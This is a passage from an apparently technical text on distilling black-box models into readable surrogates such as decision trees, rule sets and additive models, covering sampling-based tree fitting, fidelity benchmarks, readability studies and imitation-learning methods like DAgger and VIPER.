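| 75 or under | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1000 |

The question about medicines has a gain of 0.192 − 0.0432 − 0.0408 = 0.108, and the question about age has a gain of 0.008. Suppose that on the "no" side, which 60% of inputs reach, the network rates 200 of 1,000 sampled patients high, and 120 of those 200 are among the 150 patients over 80. A question about being over 80 then has a gain of about 0.076. This is smaller than 0.108, so the algorithm splits the "yes" leaf first and the "no" leaf second.

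The finished tree has three questions and matches the network on 88.6% of the sampled distribution. The match is 90% for recently admitted patients on more than five medicines, but 80% for patients over 80 with no recent stay. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a system for reasoning about decision trees, also measures fidelity at each leaf, defining it as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer there. If that number is printed beside each rule, a doctor can see which rules to trust least.

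### What the tree converges to

More samples make the estimated gains more exact. Let T* be the tree that this procedure would grow if it knew every probability in the formulas exactly, and let T be the tree it grows from n samples at each node. Bastani and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is an n such that

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim P}[T(x)=T^{*}(x)]\ge 1-\epsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

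where the outer probability is over the samples. In other words, with enough samples T almost certainly agrees with T* on almost all inputs. (Their shorter paper misprints the condition as agreement of at most ε.) The proof shows that each question in T settles on the same item as in T*, with a threshold that gets closer and closer. A small error in a threshold sends only a few inputs down the wrong branch, and once the right inputs reach a leaf, the leaf gets the right answer too.

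The theorem assumes that P has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded range and that no two questions tie exactly for the highest gain. The analyst can meet the first condition by cutting off the Gaussians' tails. The theorem gives no minimum for n.

The theorem is about agreement with T*, which can be far from f. The three-question tree above disagrees with the network on 11.4% of inputs. Extra samples would make its thresholds more exact but would not remove that disagreement, because three yes-or-no questions cannot reproduce the network. Removing it would require a larger tree or a different kind of model.

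T* is also a greedy tree. It is built by choosing the best question at each node without looking ahead, so it may not be the best tree of its size. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no items are each true for half of all patients, and a black box gives a high score when exactly one of them is true. A tree with three questions can copy this perfectly. But a question about either item alone leaves both branches half high and half low, so its gain is zero and the greedy procedure never starts. The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If a third item is slightly related to the score, the greedy procedure splits on that item first and may reach its size limit with questions of little value.

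Algorithms that search for the best whole tree avoid this problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that an analyst can use them to fit surrogates by replacing the true outcomes with f's outputs. In studies it cites, optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Exact search is slow, so SPLIT, a 2025 method, searches exactly over the upper levels of the tree and switches to greedy choices near the leaves. This would suit a surrogate because the upper levels have plenty of data and the analyst could generate new inputs for the lower ones.

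### The 2017 benchmarks

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees fitted to f's outputs on the training inputs. For yes-or-no outputs, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positives that f also predicts as positive with the share of f's positives that the tree also predicts as positive. A perfect match scores 1. For numerical outputs, they used mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better.

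| Dataset | Cases | Black box | Score of f on true outcomes | Fidelity, sampled tree | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | forest | 0.966 F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.951 F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | forest | 0.994 F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.988 F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | forest | 0.749 F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
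| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.723 F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | forest | 8.62 MSE | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | neural network | 13.77 MSE | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | forest | 4.47 MSE | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | 382 | neural network | 6.60 MSE | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The sampled tree did better in every comparison, including two on control policies that the table omits. Some margins are tiny. The 0.003 gap for the dermatology forest is roughly the weight of one patient in 366. The largest gain in F1 came on the smallest dataset, which has 97 patients. This fits the idea that sampling helps most when data are scarce, but the gain for the neural network on the same dataset was only 0.022.

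Bastani and colleagues' trees also outperformed born-again trees at every tree size they tried on the diabetes data, and varied less from run to run. Both methods drew from the same Gaussian mixture, so this comparison is better evidence that the improvement comes from sampling within each node.

### Methods since 2017

Two large comparisons from 2026 leave out the 2017 algorithm, so they don't show how it ranks among current methods. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 ways of simplifying random forests on 67 benchmark datasets and found that none was best for every purpose. For classification, the strongest method overall extracts rules from the forest's trees, so it needs access to the internals of f. Among methods that need only the forest's predictions, plain CART and CTree were still useful choices. CTree uses a statistical test to choose the feature for each split, then looks for a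 threshold.

CTree's test corrects a bias in CART, which tends to favour items with many possible thresholds because they have more chances to produce a good split by luck. An analyst who samples thousands of inputs per node needs this correction less, since luck matters less in large samples. CTree also stops growing the tree when no item has a statistically significant connection with the answers. With unlimited queries, almost any connection becomes significant, so this rule no longer keeps the tree small and the analyst has to set a size limit.

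Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, trained a neural network on many artificial datasets to output a complete decision tree when given a new dataset. With at most 100 training examples per task, its trees had an average AUC 0.069 higher on one set of benchmarks and 0.077 higher on another than those of a comparable method that learns each task from scratch. Wang and Johansson measured accuracy on true outcomes, not fidelity to a black box, but an analyst could use f's outputs as the labels. Needing few examples would help mainly when f is impractical to query many times.

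With 1,000 samples per split, as in the diabetes experiment, a tree with 15 questions needs at least 15,000 runs of f. That is trivial for a random forest on the analyst's own computer, but the expense can be a limit when f is a commercial service that charges per query. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, an algorithm similar to TREPAN that uses learning theory to calculate how much training data and how many questions the tree needs for a guaranteed error bound. The 2017 theorem does not specify such numbers.

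Choosing each query carefully can further reduce the number needed. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) encodes every possible tree of a given shape as a solution to one logical formula. By estimating how many solutions remain, the method can look for queries whose answers would rule out many trees. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining trees, ten queries would single out one tree among 1,000. However, the method assumes that f is a decision tree of that shape. A neural network almost never is, so the answers might eventually rule out every candidate.

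*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a way to build the tree gradually when f is a large language model that supervises another system. The tree starts with shallow rules and gains a question only when the language model's answer contradicts the rule that covers the case. The method relies on a rule once the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and it sends cases on repeatedly contradicted paths back to the language model. This saves queries, but the tree can only learn about situations that come up.

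A language model can also choose the queries and write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only the predictions of a model trained on stroke patients. GPT-6 Astra chose the inputs and wrote a surrogate as a weighted sum of terms. Over 32 models, its surrogates had an average R-squared of 0.976 against the models' outputs, compared with 0.959 for a standard formula that an analyst had fitted on the training inputs. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better queries, because GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. For two neural networks, query access was nearly as good as full access. Giving GPT-6 Astra the networks' internal weights as well raised the average R-squared only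 from 0.947 to 0.951.

### Choosing the query distribution

All the sampling methods depend on an estimate of how the inputs are distributed, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose half the hospital's patients are over 65, and half take more than five medicines, including 80% of the older patients but only 20% of the younger ones. Older patients on few medicines and younger patients on many then make up 20% of the real population. If the analyst draws age and medicines separately, as TREPAN does, these two groups make up 50% of the sample.

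The tree would then use more of its few questions on these patients than their numbers justify, and its rules for ordinary patients would be coarser. Some generated patients might be impossible, such as a pregnant 85-year-old. The network was trained on nobody like that, so its output is more or less arbitrary, and a doctor may mistake the resulting rule for a fault that affects real patients.

The Gaussian mixture reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, a yes-or-no diagnosis is not Gaussian, so a draw might come out at 0.4. Bastani and colleagues say that their approach extends easily to categorical items, and they list more expressive input distributions as future work. An analyst can test how realistic any sampler is by training a second classifier to tell generated records from real ones. If the classifier can do this easily, the sampler needs improving. The held-out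 inputs for the final check should always include real records, because generated inputs alone would carry over the sampler's errors.

The analyst can also require g to match f only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe versions of this for surrogates that must agree with f exactly, such as the smallest single tree equivalent to a forest. These versions require agreement only within stated limits on each item, or only in regions that contain data.

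Sampling only typical inputs has the opposite weakness of missing rare groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of patients, 1,000 draws have a 37% chance of including none of them. Drawing more samples does not fully solve this, because the gain formula weights each group by its size. A question that perfectly isolated 0.1% of inputs would have a gain of at most 0.002, compared with 0.108 for the question about medicines, so a small tree would leave it out even with unlimited samples.

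The analyst can correct this by sampling from a mixture:

$$Q=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha R$$

where R covers only the group of interest and α is the share of queries reserved for it. Take the 3% of patients with asthma whom f wrongly rated low-risk. With α = 0.2, they make up 22.4% of the queries. Adding a question about asthma then raises fidelity on Q by 0.224 instead of 0.03, and the question survives any λ below 0.112 instead of 0.015. The tree now shows the fault.

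The drawback is that fidelity on Q no longer describes ordinary patients, so the analyst should check the tree separately on ordinary records and on the asthma group. This approach also helps only if someone already suspects that asthma matters. If nobody knows which group the objective has neglected, the analyst can reserve a small share of queries for each diagnosis in turn, then look for groups where the tree's predictions differ from the network's unusually often. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends a similar loop for engineering models, in which such diagnostics trigger new sampling and refitting.

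## Choosing the form of the simple model

A decision tree is one of several kinds of readable model an analyst can fit to f's outputs. A pattern that takes one line in one form may take hundreds in another, so the choice of form affects which faults a model of limited size can show.

| Form | How it produces an answer | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Follows one path of questions to a leaf | Groups that follow different rules | Grows large for counts and gradual effects |
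| Rule list | Uses the first rule that applies | A few exceptions, then a default | Each rule depends on all the earlier ones |
| Two-level decision set | Finds the patient's group, then a rule within it | Questions about particular groups | Rules can overlap or leave patients out |
| Additive model | Adds up one curve per input | Many separate effects | Misses effects that depend on another input |
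| Tree with a linear model in each leaf | Finds the leaf, then computes a weighted sum | Effects that differ between groups | Needs many leaves for smooth interactions |
| Function tree | Multiplies curves along each path, then adds the products | Smooth interactions | The reader has to combine several curves |

### What each form states briefly

An additive model can't copy the hospital's three-question tree. Such a model gives points for each item separately and rates a patient high risk if the total passes a threshold. The tree rates a 60-year-old on nine medicines high risk with a recent hospital stay and low risk without one, so a recent stay must add points. But it rates an 85-year-old on two medicines low risk with a recent stay and high risk without one, so a recent stay must also subtract points, and no set of points can do both. The model needs two extra terms, one for recent stay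 combined with medicines and one for recent stay combined with age. The 2015 pneumonia model had pair terms of this kind.

Trees need many splits to represent rules based on counting. Suppose f rates patients high risk if they have at least three of five conditions. An additive model can represent this rule with one point per condition and a threshold of three. A tree has to test the conditions one at a time and can stop only after finding three present or three absent, so it needs 19 splits and 20 leaves. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. A diagram needs nine splits here, because branches with the same numbers of present and absent conditions can merge.

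Gradual effects can also be hard for trees, especially when inputs interact. In the definition that Friedman (2024) uses in *Function Trees*, two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested surrogates on this example, with each input spread evenly between −1 and 1:

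$$f(x)=x_1+4x_2+3x_2x_3$$

An additive model with one pair term represents this exactly. Herbinger and colleagues instead used trees with a linear model in each leaf. If such a tree cuts x₂ and x₃ into k equal regions, it leaves 0.15/k² of the variance unexplained. It should have an R-squared of 0.85 with one leaf, 0.963 with two and 0.999 with 16. The experiment gave almost the same figures, 0.963 for trees with about two leaves and 0.999 for trees with about 16. An ordinary tree, with a single number in each leaf, would need 64 leaves on an even grid to match the two-leaf linear tree.

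In another test by Herbinger and colleagues, the slope on one input depended on a yes-or-no input and on whether another input was above average, so four leaves were enough. Of the four tree-growing algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE found those leaves, while MOB and CTree split on the wrong input and grew much larger trees. MOB and CTree gave more stable trees for smooth interactions, but Herbinger and colleagues recommend that analysts also consider an additive model with pairwise interaction terms in such cases.

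Friedman's function trees handle smooth interactions by multiplication. Each node holds a curve for one input, and the model is

$$\hat F(x)=B_0+\sum_{k}\prod_{l\in p(k)}f_l(x_{j(l)})$$

where B₀ is a constant, p(k) is the path from the root to node k, and f_l is the curve at node l for input j(l). The example above takes three nodes. One holds x₁, another holds 4x₂, and a third below the second holds 0.75x₃, so the product along that path is 3x₂x₃. The algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly adding the node that most reduces the squared error. On simulated data with eight inputs, two two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, Friedman obtained nine nodes that explained 97% of the variance in the true function. To find the effect of one input, however, a reader has to look at every path that contains it, and the answer may still depend on the other inputs on those paths.

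### Rules with and without an order

As a rule list, the hospital's tree would be: if the patient had a recent stay and takes more than five medicines, high risk; otherwise, if the patient had a recent stay, low; otherwise, if the patient is over 80, high; otherwise, low. The third rule applies only to patients without a recent stay, because the first two rules cover the others. Someone who read only the third rule would wrongly conclude that every patient over 80 is high risk. Bastani and colleagues noticed the same problem in a rule list for diabetes risk, where age appeared in the first and sixth rules. To understand its effect, a reader had to work through the four rules in between.

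A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) identifies an advantage of this form, which is that any rule that applies to a case can explain the decision by itself. But two rules may apply to the same case and give opposite answers. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that well-known software produces rule-based models with this fault. It also points out that paths in decision trees can contain redundant conditions, so a path may be much longer than the shortest sufficient reason for its answer.

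Other methods let rules overlap and add up their effects. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three of these and found that people could read the individual rules but had to work hard to reconstruct a single prediction. Some rules about the same features pushed the prediction in opposite directions, and others repeated a condition with slightly different thresholds. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) avoids such overlaps by treating the choice of rules as a partitioning problem, in which each case must fall under exactly one rule. The method takes its candidate rules from the trees of a forest, so it needs access to the forest's internals.

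Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, put the cost of overlap into the objective itself. Their surrogate is a two-level decision set, in which outer conditions define groups and inner rules describe f's behaviour within each group. They called the method BETA, and a later version became known as MUSE. Leaving out constants that don't affect the choice, it looks for the set of rules R that minimises

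$$\lambda_5\,\mathrm{disagreement}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{rule\ overlap}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{feature\ overlap}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{conditions}-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{cover}$$

subject to limits on the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of each condition. Disagreement counts the cases in which a rule applies but f gives a different answer. Rule overlap counts the cases that fall under two rules, for every ordered pair of rules. Feature overlap counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule, and cover is the number of cases to which at least one rule applies. A default answer handles the rest.

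The hospital's tree converts directly into a two-level set with two groups and four rules. A simpler set has two rules, "more than five medicines: high" and "over 80: high", with low risk as the default. On the ten patients from the first example, they compare as follows:

| Measure | Two-level set | Simpler set |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 1 | 2 |
| Rule overlap | 0 | 2 |
| Feature overlap | 0 | 0 |
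| Conditions | 8 | 2 |
| Cover | 10 | 7 |
| Total with all weights at 1 | −1 | −1 |

The two sets tie. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the totals would be −892 and −298, and the two-level set would be clearly better. Three of the measures that differ here count patients and one counts conditions, so the same weights favour longer explanations on larger datasets. An analyst who wants short explanations has to change the weights or rely on the limits.

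Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard. Lakkaraju and Caruana use a search that guarantees about one fifth of the best possible score, but only on a version of the objective with large constants added to keep every term positive. With 1,000 patients and 100 candidate conditions at each level, the constant for disagreement is 10 million, while ten rules can disagree with f at most 10,000 times. With equal weights, even an explanation with no rules would meet the guarantee.

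The experiments are better evidence. On health records from about 33,000 people, Lakkaraju and Caruana copied a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression. Their two-level sets agreed with the network more often than ordinary decision sets and rule lists of similar size. Users can also choose the features for the outer conditions. A doctor who suspects that f handles smokers badly can ask for groups defined by smoking, even if smoking would not appear in the best general summary.

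### Labels, probabilities or log-odds

The best form also depends on which output of f the analyst tries to match. Many models that give a probability p first compute its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which can be any number. Suppose f starts from log-odds of −2.2 and adds 1.5 for diabetes and 1.5 for heart failure:

| Patient | Log-odds | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | −2.2 | 0.10 | low |
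| Diabetes only | −0.7 | 0.33 | low |
| Heart failure only | −0.7 | 0.33 | low |
| Both conditions | 0.8 | 0.69 | high |

An additive model matches the log-odds exactly. On the probability scale, diabetes adds 0.23 by itself but 0.36 for someone with heart failure, so a surrogate fitted to the probabilities needs an interaction term. A surrogate fitted to the labels needs only one rule, that patients with both conditions are high risk. All three describe f correctly, but a doctor who saw only the rule might think that diabetes doesn't affect f's output for patients without heart failure.

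Labels can hide a fault. If f lowers a patient's score from 0.45 to 0.30 because of asthma, the label is low either way. If nurses call patients in order of score, this change matters, and the surrogate should match the scores. If the hospital acts only on the label, labels are the natural target. Log-odds exaggerate differences between extreme probabilities. The gap between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as large in log-odds as the gap between 0.50 and 0.91, so a small tree may use up its splits separating patients who are all at negligible risk.

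Probabilities carry more information when f chooses among several answers. Suppose a network assigns a patient probabilities of 0.98 for going home, 0.019 for an ordinary ward and 0.001 for intensive care. The label is just "home", while the probabilities also show that the network rates the ward 19 times as likely as intensive care. But 0.019 and 0.001 are so small that they barely affect the simple model's training. Hinton and colleagues' distillation method therefore softens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. With T = 3, they become 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07. As T grows, fitting the softened probabilities comes close to matching the network's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities.

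In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used this approach to distil a neural network into a "soft decision tree". Each question in a soft tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Small changes to the weights change the output smoothly, so the tree can learn by the same gradual adjustments as a neural network. The distilled tree did better on new data than a soft tree trained directly on the original data. For images, a reader can view each question's weights as a picture, but for the hospital each question would be a sum of several hundred terms. An ordinary short tree is easier to read but gains less from softened targets, because a tree with three questions can give at most four different values.

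### Exact copies

When f is a forest, the born-again trees of Vidal and colleagues copy it exactly. The thresholds in the forest's splits divide the input space into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere within a box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for small blocks of boxes, then uses those results to find the smallest tree for larger blocks. Vidal and Ferry point out that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest. Checking whether two single trees are equivalent is quick.

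A single tree that exactly copies a forest can be far larger than the forest. Suppose each of five trees tests a different condition and the forest takes a majority vote. The forest's output then depends only on whether at least three of the five conditions hold, and the smallest equivalent tree has 20 leaves. With 21 such trees, the forest has 63 nodes, but the smallest equivalent tree has 705,432 leaves. An additive model can still express the rule in one line, "at least 11 of 21". So the fact that a forest has no small exact tree doesn't show that its behaviour is complicated.

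### When a network contains a small tree

A neural network may have learned something that a small tree could express, but finding the tree can still be hard. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when an algorithm can find it efficiently. The definition starts with a class of complicated models F and a class of simple models 𝒢. The algorithm receives a model f from F, including its internal weights, and a sample S of n inputs from an unknown distribution D. F is (ε, δ)-distillable into 𝒢 with n samples and time t if, for every f in F and every D, the algorithm finishes within time t and returns a g in 𝒢 such that

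$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}[g(x)\ne f(x)]\le\epsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, for "probably approximately correct". In the older theory of PAC-learning, the algorithm sees only f's answers on the sample.

The main result assumes that the network computes exactly the same function as some tree with s nodes and depth r, on d yes-or-no inputs. It also assumes that the network represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way. For every path that starts at the top of the tree, some weighted sum of the network's internal values, with weights that are not too large, must equal 1 when an input satisfies all the conditions on the path and 0 otherwise. This second assumption is a version of the "linear representation hypothesis", which many experiments on trained networks support.

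Under these assumptions, the algorithm recovers the tree to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in d, s and 2^r. If all inputs are equally likely, the time is polynomial in d and s alone. Without access to the internals, the problem is NP-hard in general, and the best known method takes longer than polynomial time even when all inputs are equally likely.

The algorithm begins with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of the network's internal values can reproduce each one. It discards those that fail, adds a condition to each of the rest, and tests the resulting combinations. Boix-Adserà proves that a network can represent only a limited number of these combinations with small weights, so the list stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the best tree from the surviving combinations.

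Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees with 100 input variables. For five trees of depth 5, the widest search recovered four trees that were right on every input and one that was right on 97% of inputs. It tested about 540,000 combinations, or 0.02% of those possible.

These networks had learned small trees because Boix-Adserà trained them to. The hospital's network probably doesn't compute a small tree, in which case the analyst can only look for the best approximation of a given size. The theory is much less useful for that problem. When arbitrarily good copies exist in 𝒢, the number of samples needed is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, which is about 300 for 1% error and 95% confidence, before a constant factor. For some classes of models, no finite number of samples is enough to find the best approximation. Boix-Adserà's result still gives the hospital a reason to ask the developer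 for access to the network's internals, since the network may contain a small tree that querying fails to find.

### What people can read

Bastani and colleagues tested readability on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a model of diabetes risk, using either a tree with 31 nodes or a shorter rule list. When asked which parts of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list, where the correct answer was that only the first three lines mattered. Over all five questions, students did significantly better with the tree (p = 0.02), despite its size. In a second test, on a model that balances a pole on a cart, a tree with 15 nodes did no worse than a decision set, with no significant difference between them.

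The trees and rule lists came from different algorithms and contained different rules, so the study didn't isolate the effect of form. The students were also shown the trees as diagrams and the lists as program code, a format that may suit doctors less. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies that disagree about the best layout. One found that people did best with tables, another that trees worked better than tables, and a third that structured text worked better than both for finding the conditions for an action.

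*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a larger study, suggests why the results vary. In it, 340 people predicted the outputs of small neural networks with the help of a linear model, a decision tree or both. The linear model helped most for judging wine quality, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most for deciding whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were nonlinear. People may therefore find a simple model easier to use when its form suits the black box.

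People also found the tree harder to use from memory than with the diagram in front of them, and the linear model didn't have this problem. A doctor who needs to remember the surrogate on a ward round may therefore do better with a short points score. With either form, people were worse at finding a change that would alter the network's answer than at predicting the answer. Doctors looking for a fault often need to test such changes, for example to work out whether removing asthma from a record would raise the score.

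The form people prefer is a poor guide to how well they understand it. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read four kinds of simplified model for loans and online fraud, and for every kind, 92–100% of their answers about the effect of a condition were correct. Their preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and a points-based one in 29%, while AI researchers chose the points-based forms in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. An analyst who picks the form they like best may therefore choose one that the hospital's doctors would rather not use.

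## Fitting a surrogate to a policy that acts over time

Unlike the readmission network, which scores each patient once without changing the next patient's record, a policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects its later inputs. Suppose a hospital uses a policy f to set a patient's insulin dose every hour. An analyst fits a tree g to several thousand hours of f's decisions, then runs g in place of f on a simulated patient. At two o'clock g gives slightly too much insulin, and by three the patient's blood sugar is lower than it would have fallen under f. The records contain no readings that low, so g's next dose is little better than a guess and may make the error worse.

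Running g in a simulator shows whether it reproduces the parts of f's behaviour that keep blood sugar under control, which a close match on recorded hours may not show. This test is useful even to an analyst who only wants to read g and never has to use it to treat a real patient.

### How errors compound

Researchers speak of behaviour cloning when a model learns only from a fixed record of another policy's decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its worst-case cost grows with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in a run. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost of a run, and let ε be the share of steps on which g would choose a different action from f while f is in control. Then

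$$J(g)\le J(f)+T^{2}\epsilon$$

The chance that g departs from f at least once in a run is at most Tε, and departing can raise the run's total loss by at most T above what it would be under f. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T²ε. Suppose g errs on one step in 1,000 in familiar states, and every action after its first error is also wrong. It then makes about 19 wrong choices on average over 200 steps and about 71 over 400. If errors had no effect on later steps, the average over 200 steps would be 0.2.

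This is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with a suitable loss function, the performance lost by copying a deterministic policy from fixed data can grow only linearly with the horizon. Their main results assume that f belongs to the class of models from which g is chosen, and an analyst who fits a short tree to a neural network deliberately breaks that assumption. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors depended strongly on the horizon when the copy could not fully represent the original, and suggests that this mismatch matters more than a shortage of examples. If so, more records of f's decisions would do little to improve a small surrogate.

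Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as insulin doses are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system. A milder problem appeared in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), where a decision tree copied a policy that balances a pole. On recorded states, the tree's forces rose and fell with the original's. But when the tree controlled the system, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the original policy had applied force smoothly.

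### The DAgger loop

The usual remedy is to collect f's answers in the states that the surrogate itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Run f, record the states it visits and its action in each, and fit a first surrogate.
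2. Run the latest surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask f what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to all the earlier data.
4. Fit a new surrogate to the whole collection and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the analyst keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. Step 3 can take hours of work when the expert is a person, but here the expert is f, so the step only requires more runs of a program. Step 2 is harder because the analyst needs a simulator or some other setting where a bad surrogate can do no harm.

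For DAgger the bound becomes

$$J(g)\le J(f)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

where ε_N is the lowest average disagreement with f that any one model in the class could achieve on the states from all N rounds. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if f takes over straight afterwards. If f can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with the horizon. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. The bound also promises little when the class is too simple for ε_N to be small.

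Ross and colleagues tested the loop on two video games. The first was a kart race on a track floating in space. A controller trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The second game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A copy trained only on the planner's own play often got stuck against obstacles, because its training data had no examples from those positions. DAgger's early copies got stuck there too, but the planner then labelled those positions and later copies learned to escape. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

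### The cart-pole case

A cart-pole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, a policy receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity, then pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Bastani and colleagues used their 2017 tree-fitting algorithm on a cart-pole policy and compared the resulting tree with a CART tree fitted only to the recorded states. Both trees had 31 nodes.

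| Policy | Agreement with f on test states | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy f | | 200.0 |
| Tree fitted with sampled states | 86.8% | 190.0 |
| CART tree | 83.8% | 35.6 |

The trees' agreement with f differs by only three percentage points, but the better tree kept nearly all of the reward while the CART tree lost over four fifths of it. The quadratic bound would not have predicted the better tree's success, because with ε at 0.132 and T at 200, T²ε is 5,280, far more than the 200 points that could be lost. Most of that tree's disagreements with f must have been harmless or easy to recover from, while the CART tree presumably made errors when the pole was close to falling. The better tree was also trained on generated states around the recorded ones, which may have helped it recover.

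The CART tree was not simply too small, because a tree with seven nodes, fitted with sampled states, earned 152.3. It pushes the cart right exactly when

$$\text{pole velocity}\ge -0.286\quad\text{and}\quad\text{pole angle}\ge -0.071$$

and left otherwise. Velocities run from −2 to 2 and angles from −0.5 to 0.5. Since the physics is the same in both directions, a sensible policy that pushes left in one state should push right in its mirror image. This rule does not. At a velocity of −0.5 and an angle of 0.2 it pushes left, because the velocity is too low. In the mirror image, with a velocity of 0.5 and an angle of −0.2, it pushes left again, because the angle is too low.

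Bastani and colleagues traced the asymmetry to the simulation, in which the cart first moves left, so the policy had explored relatively few states in which the cart moves right. In the longer version of the paper, they describe a second missing symmetry. The policy used the cart's position on the track, which should make no difference. Every run began in about the same place, so position and velocity were closely related and the policy could use either. They tested the original policy for the same symmetries and got the same results, so the simplification had not introduced these faults. They warn that the policy may fail if the starting position changes. Its perfect reward did not reveal this because it came from runs with the usual start.

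### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger, when it minimises plain disagreement, treats every wrong push alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented VIPER, which concentrates on states where a mistake is expensive. It uses two quantities that many trained policies already estimate. V(s) is the total reward that f expects from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and f takes over afterwards. The reward lost by using g is exactly the sum of the gaps between them along g's own path:

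$$\text{reward}(f)-\text{reward}(g)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{g}}\big[V_t(s)-Q_t(s,g(s))\big]$$

where d_t^g is the distribution of states that g reaches at step t. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples the collected states in proportion to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the cost of the worst action available. Suppose f expects 100 more points. If the pole is upright and still, f can easily undo a wrong push, so the weight is close to 0. If the pole is about to fall, a wrong push might leave only 2 more points, and the weight is 98.

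An example in the paper shows why choosing a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original policy can lead to the wrong choice. A corridor has a prize of 30 below a trapdoor near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The original policy walks left and drops through the trapdoor. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with it everywhere except at the trapdoor, but it walks past the trapdoor and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right earns 29.5, even though it disagrees with the original policy almost everywhere.

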